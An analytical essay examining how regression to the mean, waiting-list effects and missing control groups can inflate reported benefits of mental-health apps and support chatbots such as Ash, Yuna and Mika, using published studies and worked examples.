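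Distressed people's chances of recovering without a chatbot seem to depend heavily on how long they have been unwell. Clark and colleagues cite studies of recent depression and anxiety in primary care in which 50–70% of patients recovered within a few months with only modest help from a family doctor. Among people who had been ill for six months or more, they put recovery on waiting lists at about 20% for depression and rarely above 5% for anxiety disorders. A company that knows its users' scores but not how long they have been unwell could be wrong by a factor of three or more about how many would recover anyway.

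The 20% agrees with *Untreated short-term course of major depression* (Posternak and Miller, 2001), which pooled 19 small trials with 221 depressed outpatients on waiting lists. Over 2 to 20 weeks, their scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, which patients fill in themselves, fell by 15.7%, or nearly 4 points from an average of 24.3. Scores on the Hamilton scale, which an interviewer rates, fell by 11.9%. In the studies that gave individual results, 15 of 76 people (20%) improved enough to count as responders in an antidepressant trial. People with a diagnosed disorder who volunteer for therapy trials therefore improve less on their own than the primary-care figures might suggest.

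### Do waiting lists hold people back?

Being on a waiting list may also change how people fare without treatment, which is what the list is meant to measure. According to Tong and colleagues, Furukawa and colleagues argued in 2014 that a waiting list may be a nocebo, the harmful counterpart of a placebo. Furukawa's team used a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments indirectly through the trials they have in common, to compare several kinds of control group with face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy. People on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment and expected none. The suspected reason is that people who have been promised therapy stop trying to get better in other ways. They might put off seeing their doctor, for example, or skip an evening class.

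Tong and colleagues reply that the waiting-list groups in their trials improved by 0.23 in the first eight weeks and 0.29 by 24 weeks, both statistically significant changes. In the abstract they treat this as a refutation, but in the discussion they acknowledge that they lacked a no-treatment group and that the effect might exist only among people who want face-to-face therapy.

A waiting list could hold people back even while their scores fall. If Ruth would have gone from 16 to 11 on her own but reaches only 13 because she is waiting for the app, her record shows a 3-point improvement even though waiting has left her 2 points worse off. Furukawa's claim is about that 2-point gap, which can't be measured from before-and-after scores. For the same reason, Tong and colleagues go too far when they call waiting lists "efficacious in the short term" and recommend watchful waiting on that basis.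 People improved while they waited, but much of that improvement may have had nothing to do with waiting.

Furukawa's figures are compatible with a nocebo effect, because people on waiting lists did worse than people in nearly every other kind of control group. The figures would look the same if waiting were harmless and the other groups got more help. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people either to a waiting list or to a group with no promise of treatment, though this would be ethically awkward because the second group would leave the trial with nothing. If Furukawa is right, the waiting-list figures understate how much people improve on their own, and trials that use waiting lists make treatments look better than they are.

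### Control groups that barely moved

Some control groups don't improve at all. *Digital Therapeutic (Mika) Targeting Distress in Patients With Cancer* (Springer, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested a German app that offers symptom tracking, articles and short courses in coping with the illness. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. The analysis included 218 patients, 119 of them in a waiting-list control group with no limits on other care. Over 12 weeks, the control group's average distress went from 6.0 to 5.9 on a scale of 0 to 10. On scales of 0 to 21, average anxiety stayed at 8.2 and average depression rose from 6.6 to 7.5.

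The app's users improved modestly. Their distress scores fell from 6.0 to 5.1, and their depression scores fell by 0.8, from 7.2 to 6.4. The control group's depression scores rose by 0.9, so more than half of the difference in depression change between the groups came from people without the app getting worse. A single-arm study of the same users would have shown only the 0.8 improvement.

The flat line is probably due in part to how patients entered the trial. They needed a cancer diagnosis or relapse within the past five years but didn't have to reach a minimum level of distress, so the trial did not select people for a high score on one particular day. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of them volunteered through social media advertisements or support groups, and 72% were over the threshold for clinically significant distress, compared with the usual 30–60% of cancer patients.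 But they may have been distressed for a long time, as they had received their diagnosis two years earlier on average. If their usual level of distress was high, their scores had no lower level to return to, and serious illness can prolong distress or make it worse. Tong and colleagues left out trials of people with cancer and other medical conditions, so their averages don't cover patients like these.

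The way Springer and colleagues handled missing answers might also have hidden some improvement. When patients dropped out, the researchers carried their last score forward, which records no change. But only five control participants had missing questionnaires, and in a separate analysis that excluded people with missing questionnaires, the control group's distress rose slightly, from 5.7 to 5.9. Some control participants also had help. Seventeen had psychotherapy during the study, and 28 had used Mika, which is free to download, before the researchers gave them access.

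The remaining explanations are harder to check. Patients knew which group they were in, so disappointment or a habit of waiting could have limited the control group's improvement, as Furukawa would expect. The season and the pandemic may also have contributed. The trial recruited in Germany between September and November 2021 and measured people again 12 weeks later, in winter, when many people feel worse.

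## When people open a support app, and how mood moves around one conversation

How much chatbot users would improve on their own depends largely on whether they start at a low point. The cancer patients waiting for access to Mika apparently did not start at one, and their distress did not change. It seems plausible that people turn to a support chatbot in a bad week, but testing this requires information about the weeks before the first questionnaire, and an app's own records seldom go back that far.

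### Symptoms before treatment starts

In *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021) used Sweden's national health registers to follow 538,577 people aged 6 to 59 who started an SSRI, the most common type of antidepressant, after at least a year without one. They counted suicides and hospital visits for suicide attempts month by month. In the month before the first prescription, the rate was equivalent to 67.5 incidents a year for every 1,000 people. In within-person comparisons, the risk in that month was 7.35 times as high as a year earlier. The rate fell to 48.6 in the first month on the drug and to 19.8 in the twelfth, when the risk was still 2.7 times as high as a year before treatment.

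The worst month came just before treatment began, partly because a suicide attempt brings a person to hospital, where a doctor may prescribe the drug. In milder cases too, the event that lowers someone's mood may lead them to seek help. Everyone in the data took the drug, so we can't separate its effect on the later fall in suicidal behaviour from recovery that would have happened without it. Suicidal behaviour is rare even in this group, so the height of the peak is a poor guide to ordinary low mood.

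For young people, the change over time points the opposite way from the randomised evidence. In the Swedish data, patients under 18 had a lower risk in the first month on the drug than in the month before. But the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline for depression, reports that in placebo-controlled trials antidepressants were associated with a higher risk of suicidal behaviour in adults under 25. Lagerberg and colleagues cite similar trial results for children and adolescents. The trials have limits, since they tend to be short and usually exclude people with a history of suicidal thoughts, and the guideline concludes that, overall, antidepressants reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Still, the Swedish and trial findings can both be true. If young patients start the drug at the peak of a crisis, their risk can fall over the next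 month even while the drug keeps it higher than it would otherwise have been.

Online therapy records can show how symptoms change before treatment starts. Hammerfald, Jahren and Solbakken (2025), in *The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT*, analysed records from Braive, a Scandinavian service whose patients fill in questionnaires at sign-up and begin a course about nine days later on average. Between sign-up and the first module, PHQ-9 scores fell by *d* = 0.34. During the course, patients who began it with at least moderate symptoms improved by *d* = 0.43, which isn't much more. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so the periods covered by the two pre-course questionnaires overlap, and a real change in mood between them would show up only in part.

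Anxiety scores fell much further, by *d* = 1.00, but the second measurement came in module 2, after some treatment. Only people who scored above a cut-off on two screening questions got the full anxiety questionnaire at sign-up, so some of the fall must come from that selection. Hammerfald and colleagues call the early improvement somewhat unexpected and suggest that the decision to start treatment, the assessment or the personal recommendation may have helped. They mention regression to the mean when discussing a different finding, that patients who started worse improved more, but it would also help explain the early fall.

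The evidence for chatbots is thinner, and the case rests largely on an analogy with clinics, which could understate or overstate regression to the mean. Getting a prescription takes an appointment, and the worst may be over by then. A person can download an app within minutes of a quarrel, so their first score may fall closer to their worst day. But because downloading is so easy, some people do it out of curiosity or because their employer sent a link, and they may be feeling no worse than usual.

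### The same dip in people's pay

Economists know this pattern from job training. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter found that trainees' average earnings fall just before they join a programme, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Smith notes in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* that researchers have since seen it in many other programmes. It makes sense that people who have just lost a job have the most reason and the most time to retrain, and some of them would have found work again anyway. An evaluator who compares trainees' earnings before and after the course credits the course with that rebound.

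A common remedy is to subtract the change in earnings among similar people who never enrolled, a method economists call difference-in-differences. This removes pay growth shared by everyone but not the rebound, because the comparison group had no dip to recover from. *The Pre-programme Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) used a large social experiment to establish what people who had chosen to join a programme would have earned without it. Both the simple before-and-after comparison and difference-in-differences failed against that benchmark.

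Heckman and Smith also found that changes in labour-force status, such as losing a job or starting to look for one, were better predictors of who joined a training programme than changes in earnings. Methods that adjust only for past earnings therefore miss some of the differences between trainees and other people. If chatbots are similar, a breakup or a redundancy would predict a download better than a rising PHQ-9 score. Two new users might both score 16, one a week after a breakup and the other for no reason she can name. Their prospects would differ, but a company that adjusted only for the starting score would treat them as the same.

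### Passing crises and long-standing symptoms

The average dip hides people whose earnings had long been low. Ashenfelter and Card found that trainees' earnings differed from other people's by a permanent gap, a temporary gap, and a separate trend. Among chatbot users, the temporary gap corresponds to a passing crisis and the permanent gap to long-standing symptoms.

Suppose three people download a chatbot on the same day and each scores 16. Anna usually scores 11 and is having a bad fortnight. Ben has scored about 16 for years. Carla is getting worse by 2 points a month. Without any help, Anna would score about 13 four weeks later, according to the gradual-return model with a weekly correlation of 0.8, while Ben would still score 16 and Carla would score 18. If the chatbot lowers everyone's score by 2 points, the company's records will show improvements of about 5 points for Anna, 2 for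 Ben and none for Carla, although it helped all three equally.

Real users probably include all three kinds, but a first questionnaire can't show in what proportions. *Exploring personalized psychotherapy for depression*, a modelling study, cites earlier research finding that people get treatment on average eight years after their first depressive episode. They may not have been depressed throughout, but the delay suggests that many have a long history of depression by the time they are treated, and the waiting-list figures showed that long illnesses seldom clear up quickly.

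The topics people raise with a general-purpose chatbot also suggest a mixture. Anthropic's study of emotional conversations with its chatbot, Claude, found people asking for advice at turning points, such as a career move or trouble in a relationship, but also people with persistent loneliness or chronic symptoms. Following people for longer would partly help to distinguish these groups. *Trajectories of depression and anxiety symptom change during psychological therapy* (Saunders, Buckman and colleagues, 2019) sorted patients into four typical courses of depression and five of anxiety. Most could be distinguished by the third session, but two of the depression courses could not.

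### Before and after a session with Yuna

Low points can also last an hour, which affects what a single conversation appears to do. Yuna is an app that employers offer to their staff, with an AI coach that users can talk to by text or voice. Before each session, users rate their mood and stress on two sliders, which the app records as numbers from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. It invites them to rate themselves again afterwards. *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna* (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year's records from 5,549 users, with no control group. Average mood and stress scores both fell from 0.54 before a session to 0.45 after it, and sessions averaged about 20 minutes.

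The published effect sizes are moderate, at *d* = 0.55 for mood and 0.56 for stress. Dividing the change of 0.09 by the spread of the starting ratings (0.22 for mood and 0.24 for stress) gives about 0.4. The published figures are probably larger because they were calculated using the variation left over in the statistical model, which is smaller. McAlister and colleagues note that their figures resemble those from trials of single-session treatments, but warn that the comparison illustrates only scale because those trials had control groups.

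Short bursts of distress could explain the average improvement. If someone opens the app feeling 0.2 worse than usual, and that distress halves every hour, she will feel about 0.04 better 20 minutes later without any help, which is nearly half the average improvement. McAlister and colleagues mention that people may start sessions when they are most distressed and calm down naturally. Careless ratings can't explain the improvement, because nobody needed a minimum score to start a session, so errors in either direction roughly cancel out over thousands of sessions. Nor can moods that last for weeks, since at a weekly correlation of 0.8 a bad mood loses less than a thousandth of its strength in 20 minutes.

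The missing ratings are a bigger problem. The second rating was optional, and users skipped it in 75.3% of sessions, which leaves 3,931 sessions by 1,570 people. A session ends when the user presses "finish", so a person who closed the app in annoyance probably never reached the sliders. If mood didn't change at all in the unrated sessions, the average improvement across all sessions would be about 0.02, instead of the 0.09 found in rated sessions. McAlister and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed only first sessions and only repeat users, but neither check covers people who gave no second rating.

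The starting rating was the strongest predictor of improvement. People who started one standard deviation worse than average improved by about 0.12 more on mood, while the average improvement in the same model was 0.11. The model therefore predicts no improvement for a woman who starts one standard deviation better than average. A coach that helps most in the worst moments would produce this pattern, but so would regression to the mean, and McAlister and colleagues say they can't rule it out. Longer sessions were also associated with more improvement, but they give distress more time to fade.

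Among the 1,838 users who came back, the mood rating at the start of a session improved by 0.0002 with each further session, which would add up to 0.02 over a hundred sessions. If the 0.09 gained in a single session had lasted, the next session would have started better, so most of the gain must have worn off in between. People may also have come back only when they felt bad again, in which case the starting ratings can't show how they felt the rest of the time. McAlister and colleagues describe a gradual improvement, but add that it would be expected if the people who had benefited were the ones who returned.

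Three of the four authors work for Fit Minded, a firm that Yuna pays for scientific services. The fourth, an unpaid academic, reviewed the manuscript but had no access to the raw data.

Users can report large changes within one session without being in a crisis. Amo, Prentice and Lieder (2023), in *A Gamified Mobile App That Helps People Develop the Metacognitive Skills*, paid 63 volunteers to complete one session with an app that teaches coping exercises without a chatbot. Negative emotions, negative beliefs and the urge to react badly fell by *d* = 0.82 on average. The volunteers came for the money at a time that suited the researchers, so crisis-timed help-seeking is unlikely to explain the drop. But the app starts by asking users to think of a situation that upsets them, which may itself create a low point. People who have just finished an exercise can also guess which answers the researchers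 hope for.

### How people's words change when they talk to Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed what people wrote and used no questionnaires. Anthropic started from about 4.5 million conversations held in April 2025 and picked out 131,484 in which people sought things like advice, counselling or company. In conversations with at least six user messages, an automated classifier rated the tone of the first three and the last three from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and personal relationships typically ended slightly more positively than they began.

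Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that changes in sentiment during a conversation cluster around zero and lean slightly positive, with no change as the most common result. The classifier that measured sentiment was a version of Claude. It agreed with the established labels for 92.4% of film reviews, but for only 67.6% of tweets, where it had to choose between positive, negative and neutral.

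Anthropic acknowledges that the study covers language in single conversations, so it can't establish what people felt or whether any benefit lasted, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude caused the change. Its researchers also called the results preliminary in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). The most important caveat for regression to the mean is that people may describe a problem in their first messages and discuss it in more neutral language later, as Anthropic notes in a footnote. Someone who begins by writing how furious she is with her sister and then asks how to word a text message moves from negative to neutral, half a point up the scale, even if she is still just as furious.

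The classifier is instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion a person expresses, which widens the gap between its ratings and how people feel. For example, someone who writes about feeling at peace with the thought of death counts as positive. This may be sensible for measuring tone, but it would be dangerous to treat the ratings as a measure of wellbeing.

Users also decide when a conversation ends. Some stop once they feel better, which biases the last three messages toward a positive tone, and people who give up after two messages don't appear in the data at all. Anthropic finds the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, and a large drop in tone would have been a bad sign. But a conversation that slowed a person's recovery could still end with a more positive tone than it began, and detecting the slower recovery would take a comparison group.

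### What a journaling group removes and leaves

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared chatting with an AI to journaling. The researchers paid 334 people to have three conversations of about five minutes each with OpenAI's GPT-4 on randomly chosen topics, such as gratitude, guilt or a time when they felt depressed. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics for about a minute each and got no reply. After each topic, both groups rated how happy they felt from 0 to 100. People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics that the groups shared, and the gap was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones.

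Nobody signed up because of a bad evening, so the design removes the effect of when people seek help. It also removes most of the effect of recalling something painful and putting it into words, since both groups did that. The texts the two groups wrote before GPT-4 answered were similar in length, tone and content, which suggests that the groups approached the task in much the same way.

Heffner and colleagues randomised the topics, but they don't describe randomly assigning people to the chat and journaling groups, and the groups differed. The chat group averaged 45 years old and was 43% female, while the journaling group averaged 37 and was 62% female. The journaling group had also filled in eleven wellbeing questionnaires before starting, which could have worsened their mood, while the chat group had answered only a handful of single questions. The chat group's advantage on negative topics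 remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and depressive symptoms, but adjustment can't account for every difference between the groups. The chat group also lost people who didn't finish all three conversations, some of whom may not have enjoyed them.

Chat users also had longer to recover. They rated their happiness about five minutes after being told to describe a time when they felt depressed, while journalers did so after about one minute. The extra four minutes would let some of the sadness fade regardless of who or what was answering, and a more painful memory leaves more sadness to fade. That could explain part of the larger gap on negative topics. Other evidence favours the chatbot. GPT-4's messages were usually more positive than the user's, and their tone predicted the tone of the user's next message, most strongly on negative topics.

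The conversations also support Anthropic's footnote. People's messages became more positive during conversations about sad topics and slightly less positive during conversations about happy ones. The topic set the tone of the first message, and later messages drifted back towards the middle. A service whose users mostly bring sad topics would see only the shift towards more positive messages.

Heffner and colleagues didn't ask people to rate their momentary happiness just before each topic, so their data don't establish the "increasing happiness" in the title. Writing about guilt or hurt feelings for a minute may well make people less happy, and the journaling research that Heffner and colleagues cite mostly finds benefits only after people have journaled for a long time. Without earlier ratings, or a group that did neither task, nobody can tell whether the conversations raised people's happiness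 or just lowered it less than journaling did.

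## Evaluations of mental-health apps without a comparison group

Yuna's evaluators had a year of ratings and no control group, and many companies study their own users in the same way. The textbook chapter *Limitations of the pre-post design* explains that this design is attractive because it seems easy to measure people before and after an intervention and look for a meaningful change. The results nearly always make the intervention look better than it is. Medical researchers have understood why for decades, but the design persists in other fields, perhaps because its problems aren't obvious. A study of Ash, Slingshot's support chatbot, gives enough detail to see where this bias could come from.

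### The 305 users in the Ash pilot

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, analysed data that Ash users supplied between 15 May and 15 September 2025. Hull works for Slingshot. The app asked new users to complete the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and questionnaires about loneliness, social support and daily activity, and asked again after two, four, six and ten weeks.

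The users came through adverts on Meta. The analysis included only those who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start and answered at least one later round of questions. The researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addictions or suicidal thoughts that called for immediate referral. Of 1,808 user records, 305 (about one in six) met every condition.

An advert for a mental-health app probably appeals most to people who are having a bad week. The cut-off then selects again for high first scores. The follow-up rule drops everyone who never answered again. Some of them presumably felt better and others disliked the app, so it's unclear which way dropping them shifts the result. Hull and colleagues found no clear difference in symptoms between users who later stopped answering and those who carried on, but they checked this only among the 305 users.

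By week 10, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen from 15.5 to 10.2 (*d* = 0.93) and the average GAD-7 score from 13.1 to 9.4 (*d* = 0.79). The week-10 scores must come from people who joined by 6 July, because anyone who joined later could not reach week 10 before data collection ended.

Hull and colleagues also used a statistical model to group users by how their scores changed over time. They call 48.2% of users non-responders, because their scores barely changed and stayed above the cut-off. Another 42.3% improved gradually, and 9.5% improved so quickly that they were below the cut-off by week 2. All three groups started with similar symptoms. This grouping can't explain why people's scores did or didn't change. Even without Ash, Anna, whose bad fortnight would have ended anyway, would count as an improver, and Ben, who has scored 16 for years, would count as a non-responder.

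### How far the scores might have fallen anyway

The hypothetical PHQ-9 pool from the arithmetic section gives a rough idea of how untreated people's scores would have changed. Scores in the pool have a standard deviation of 6, and part of that spread comes from moods that fade week by week. If the pool averages 10, people who start at 15.5 are 5.5 points above average. Without treatment, that gap would shrink by 30% in two weeks and 54% in ten. If the pool averages 6, they start 9.5 points above average, so their scores would drop by more points.

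The table compares these falls with those among Ash users. Hull and colleagues publish averages for weeks 6 and 10. The Ash figures for weeks 2 and 4 are approximate because they combine the six-week average with the researchers' estimates of how much smaller the later improvements were.

| Weeks after the start | Fall among Ash users | Untreated, pool average 10 | Untreated, pool average 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
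| 2 | about 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | about 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Regression to the mean would explain more than half of the ten-week improvement in the first pool and nearly all of it in the second. Both pools are invented, so the close match in the last column is partly luck, and a bell curve is a poor fit for a pool with a low average. Some users also qualified through their anxiety score alone, so their PHQ-9 scores should fall less than the formula implies, but the scores of people who answered the advert in an unusually bad week should fall further. The published scores are consistent with a chatbot that reduced symptom scores by a couple of points or one that had no effect.

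Users also reported less loneliness (*d* = 0.60) and more social support (*d* = 0.56) by week 10. The researchers set no cut-off on those scales, but regression to the mean can still affect them. People who answer gloomily about their mood probably answer gloomily about their friends too, so selecting people for high depression scores also selects many who feel lonelier than usual.

In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI reported social results from a ten-week study with New York University, apparently this one. According to the slides, Ash users gained one new relationship they could rely on, 72% became less lonely and 75% felt more connected. In the paper, the average number of people users felt they could depend on rose by about a third of a person, from 1.84 to 2.18. The 72% is also hard to judge without a comparison group. In the invented pool with an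 average PHQ-9 score of 10, more than 60% of people who start at 10 or more would score lower four weeks later without treatment.

### The argument from published benchmarks

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, the improvement may reflect spontaneous remission or placebo effects. They don't mention regression to the mean, although their entry rule makes some of it almost certain. They argue that the gains are too large for spontaneous remission or placebo effects to explain, and cite three published figures: a 16% average improvement in symptoms among control groups in psychotherapy trials, a placebo effect of *g* = 0.28 for digital interventions, and a spontaneous remission rate of 12.5%. They write that Ash users did better than all three, and that this suggests something specific to the AI may have contributed.

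Comparing an app's results with published benchmarks is reasonable when a control group is missing, but the three figures used here measure different things. The average PHQ-9 score of Ash users fell by 34%, which can be compared with a 16% average improvement. But the 16% comes from a meta-analysis whose title lists rates of response, remission, reliable change and deterioration. Those are all shares of people who pass some threshold, so 16% may well be the share of control participants who responded, and Hull and colleagues don't report that share for Ash. The 12.5% is also a share of people, and it leaves out everyone who improved without getting well. In Whiteford's model, 23% of untreated adults remit within three months, so that benchmark would have given a different impression. Judging by its source's title, the placebo figure concerns anxiety, yet the paper compares it with the result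 for depression too.

A user can recover naturally, regress toward her usual level of symptoms and feel encouraged by the app all in the same month. Her improvement is therefore evidence of the chatbot's own effect only if it exceeds the combined effect of all three, so exceeding the benchmark for each one separately isn't enough. A placebo effect measured against no treatment leaves out the first two, because untreated people also recover and regress toward the mean.

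The benchmark trials also recruited people differently. Trial participants usually agree to a lengthy process and often need a diagnosis, whereas an Ash user can tap an advert and complete her first questionnaire within minutes. When a clinic screens people some time before a trial's first measurement, part of the fall in symptom scores happens before that measurement, as it did at Braive between sign-up and the start of the course.

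In their results section, Hull and colleagues go further and write that the findings hold "when adjusted for" spontaneous remission and placebo effects. Their analysis plan describes no such adjustment, so they presumably mean the comparison with published figures.

The evaluation of Ash also describes its effect sizes as somewhat larger than those for psychotherapy in a 2023 meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues, which were 0.61 for depression and 0.54 for anxiety. This comparison mixes two meanings of *d*, because the psychotherapy figures are almost certainly differences between treated people and a control group, while Ash's figures are changes within one group. It would be fairer to compare Ash's figures with the change within control groups. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, a meta-analysis, puts that change at 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64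 under usual care, across 280 trials. Usual care is probably the closer match for Ash users, since 36% were taking psychiatric medication and 24% were in psychotherapy. Subtracting 0.64 from Ash's 0.93 for depression leaves 0.29, about half the psychotherapy figure, and subtracting 0.37 leaves 0.56. Neither result is a trustworthy estimate of Ash's effect, because control groups differ so much from one trial to the next.

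### The dispute over before-and-after effect sizes

Ash's 0.93 is a before-and-after effect size, a kind that Cuijpers and his colleagues argued meta-analyses should avoid as far as possible. Kösters (2017) replied to them in *Every effect size has its place*.

The main objection to evaluations without a comparison group is that a change within a group mixes the treatment's effect with everything else that happened. In depression, up to 40% of patients recover within a few months even without treatment. A meta-analysis makes this worse by averaging over studies that differ in length and recruitment, which alter the size of the change even when the treatment is the same. In some meta-analyses of before-and-after changes, more than 90% of the variation between studies is beyond what chance would produce.

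Calculating an effect size from before-and-after scores also requires the correlation between those scores, which few trials report. Many analysts have assumed a correlation of 0.7 or 0.75 with no data to support the choice. In 16 trials that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with antidepressants and had individual records available, the true correlations were considerably lower. Using fixed values instead of the true ones changed the pooled effects by between −0.38 and +0.07, with the largest errors when the assumed correlation was 0.9.

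Comparing the change in a treated group from one study with the change in an untreated group from another, as the subtraction above did for Ash, doesn't help. Patients in an open study know they will get the treatment, while those in a trial know that chance will decide, so the two kinds of study may attract different people.

Kösters concedes that before-and-after effect sizes may not suit the summary of experiments and are hard to use properly, but he argues that they can expose a bias that the difference between groups conceals. If patients on a placebo improve unusually little, the drug will look better than it is, and only the change within the placebo group shows this. He concludes that the choice of effect size should depend on the research question. That seems right, but it offers little support to a single-arm study, since his best example needs a placebo group. Both sides would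 probably accept a before-and-after figure as a description of how users fared. The disagreement with Hull and colleagues is over whether the figure is also evidence of Ash's effect.

### Quick gains and heavy users

Ash users made about 70% of their six-week improvement in the first two weeks. Similarly, in the 2021 evaluation of Youper, an earlier AI therapy app, 4,517 users improved over the first two weeks and then levelled off. A chatbot that works quickly and has lasting benefits could produce this pattern, but passing moods also fade fastest at the start, and people may answer the questions differently once the form is familiar.

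Use of the app declines on a similar schedule. The average user in the Ash pilot spent 248 minutes talking to it in the first two weeks, 143 in the next two, and 94 in the two after that. Hull and colleagues first tested whether people improved more in the fortnights when they used Ash more, without adjusting for which fortnight it was. Use and improvement both peaked at the beginning, so they would tend to be correlated even if the conversations had no effect. Even so, the association was weak. Depression scores fell more when people used Ash on more days, but minutes of use were not clearly linked to depression, and no measure of use predicted a change in anxiety.

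A second analysis accounted for the fortnight, but it divided users into the three groups that the earlier model had formed from their scores. Each extra day of use in a fortnight was associated with a PHQ-9 change about 0.14 points better among the gradual improvers and 0.22 points worse among the non-responders. Hull and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the groups and conclude that consistent engagement predicted greater symptom reduction. But the analysis had already sorted people by whether they improved before it looked for what was associated with improvement. A simple possible explanation for the result among non-responders, who made up nearly half the sample, is that people return to a support app more often when they are doing badly.

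Several other things could link use to improvement. People who find an app useless stop opening it, so heavy users are more likely to be satisfied with it. People whose depression is lifting may also have more energy for a daily check-in. Hull and colleagues describe a "good enough" pattern in which people leave because they feel better, but only 22.3% of those who stopped before week 6 had improved beforehand.

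The direction of the link between improvement and the bond with the chatbot is also unclear. At week 2, users rated how well they and Ash were working together, and those who gave high ratings were more likely to belong to the rapidly improving group. That group had already dropped below the clinical cut-off by then, and people who feel much better after two weeks may think well of whatever they have been using.

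Larger gains among people who start off worse are also ambiguous, because regression to the mean produces them too. Evaluators of an app that admits everyone can create a cut-off after the fact by reporting only the users whose starting scores were "elevated". Braive's figure for patients with at least moderate symptoms is an example, and so, in a way, is Yuna's finding that the worst-off users gained most per session. It would help if evaluators also reported how scores changed for users below the cut-off. If those users' symptom scores rose while everyone else's fell, regression to the mean would be a likely explanation. The published Ash results don't allow this check, because the entry rule excluded those users.

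### Ash without an entry cut-off

The second Ash study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), had no minimum score. It followed 1,284 people who joined between January and June 2026 and answered single questions about their lives at the start and four weeks later. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth lists it among his sources of pay or funding.

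The changes were small, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.26. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale of 0 to 10, satisfaction with relationships from 4.50 to 5.03 on a scale of 1 to 9, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02 out of 10. Users left home on 5.10 days a week, up from 4.83. The effect sizes in the pilot were 0.93 and 0.79, and one would expect a drop of this kind after removing the cut-off. The comparison is loose, though, because single questions about everyday life may also be less sensitive to change than a symptom questionnaire.

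Even without a cut-off, people may join in a bad month. Life satisfaction at the start explained 28% of the variation in life satisfaction at week 4, a correlation of 0.53. This isn't a true retest correlation, since everyone was using Ash in between, but it suggests that people keep only about half of their distance from their usual level over four weeks. If these users would have averaged about 6 in an ordinary month, regression to the mean alone would produce the whole half-point rise. The researchers cite a cross-national average of 6.7. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect regression to the mean or natural recovery, which the pilot paper did not say plainly. They also cite the pilot under a different title, which calls it a "real-world pilot" and doesn't claim that the AI is safe or reduces depression.

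They again use benchmarks, writing that the gain in sleep quality was comparable to that of patients taking medication, and the gain in life satisfaction to that of people on an eight-week wellbeing course, "controlling for length of intervention". If that means dividing each gain by the number of weeks, it favours the shorter study. In the gradual-return model, a person who starts 6 points below her usual level and gets no help gains an average of 0.9 points a week over four weeks but only 0.6 a week over eight.

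More use again went with better results. After adjustment for starting scores, ten more active days in the month went with life satisfaction about 0.27 points higher, while the number of messages a person sent made no clear difference. No measure of use explained more than 1.2% of the remaining variation in people's functioning. Van Swearingen and colleagues recommend that developers encourage people to come back regularly rather than have longer conversations. That advice assumes that returning causes the improvement. Adjusting for starting scores can't rule out that people whose lives were settling down also found it easier to keep up a habit. The group reports that its earlier work found improvement among both intensive users and people who used Ash in short bursts. They take this to mean that some people need only brief exchanges, but the same pattern would appear if the amount of use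 mattered little.

The question is more pressing because they think purpose-built mental-health chatbots should be trained by reinforcement learning with reward signals for health improvement, in addition to or in place of signals for use and satisfaction. A developer who mistakes regression to the mean for health improvement could then build that mistake into the chatbot.

### What a single-arm study can establish

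A study can show whether people will talk to a chatbot without using a comparison group. In the 2026 study of Ash, the median user was active on 19 of 28 days and logged about 39 hours of sessions, though some of that time may have been idle because the app counted up to 120 minutes for any session left open. These figures overstate typical use. Participants had to answer the questionnaire at week 4, and Van Swearingen and colleagues found that they used Ash more than a random sample of its users over the same period.

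Researchers can also examine what the system itself does. Hull and colleagues gave Ash ten test messages about delusions, suicidal thoughts and similar problems, 100 times each. An automated judge accepted 87.7% of the replies, and the safety filters blocked the rest. During the pilot, the filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and staff found no missed crisis in a random sample of 1,200. That is reassuring, but zero misses in that sample is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.25%, or some 18 of the sessions that the filters didn't flag. A control group would not make these figures more informative, because a user's natural recovery doesn't affect whether a filter catches a message.

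Harms to users are harder to assess. A single-arm study can reveal an unusual event that is easy to trace to the chatbot, such as a person acting on dangerous advice, but it shows much less about common problems that come and go anyway. Van Swearingen and colleagues tested the worry that flattering chatbots inflate people's view of themselves by asking people whether they had special abilities that others lack. The average answer hardly changed (2.19 at the start and 2.18 later, on a scale of 1 to 4). A large increase would have been alarming, but an average would not show a slight effect on a few vulnerable people, and one question can't measure much.

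The pilot's figures on worsening symptoms are the weakest part of its safety case. By week 10, 3.8% of users had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 and 1.2% on the GAD-7, compared with 12% on waiting lists in a published meta-analysis. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 305, so Hull and colleagues must have counted a smaller group, presumably those who were still answering. People who got worse may have been the most likely to leave. People selected when their symptoms are high are also less likely to worsen further, whatever they do next. A chatbot that slowed recovery could therefore have a low deterioration rate, and its users would still, on average, report feeling better than when they started.

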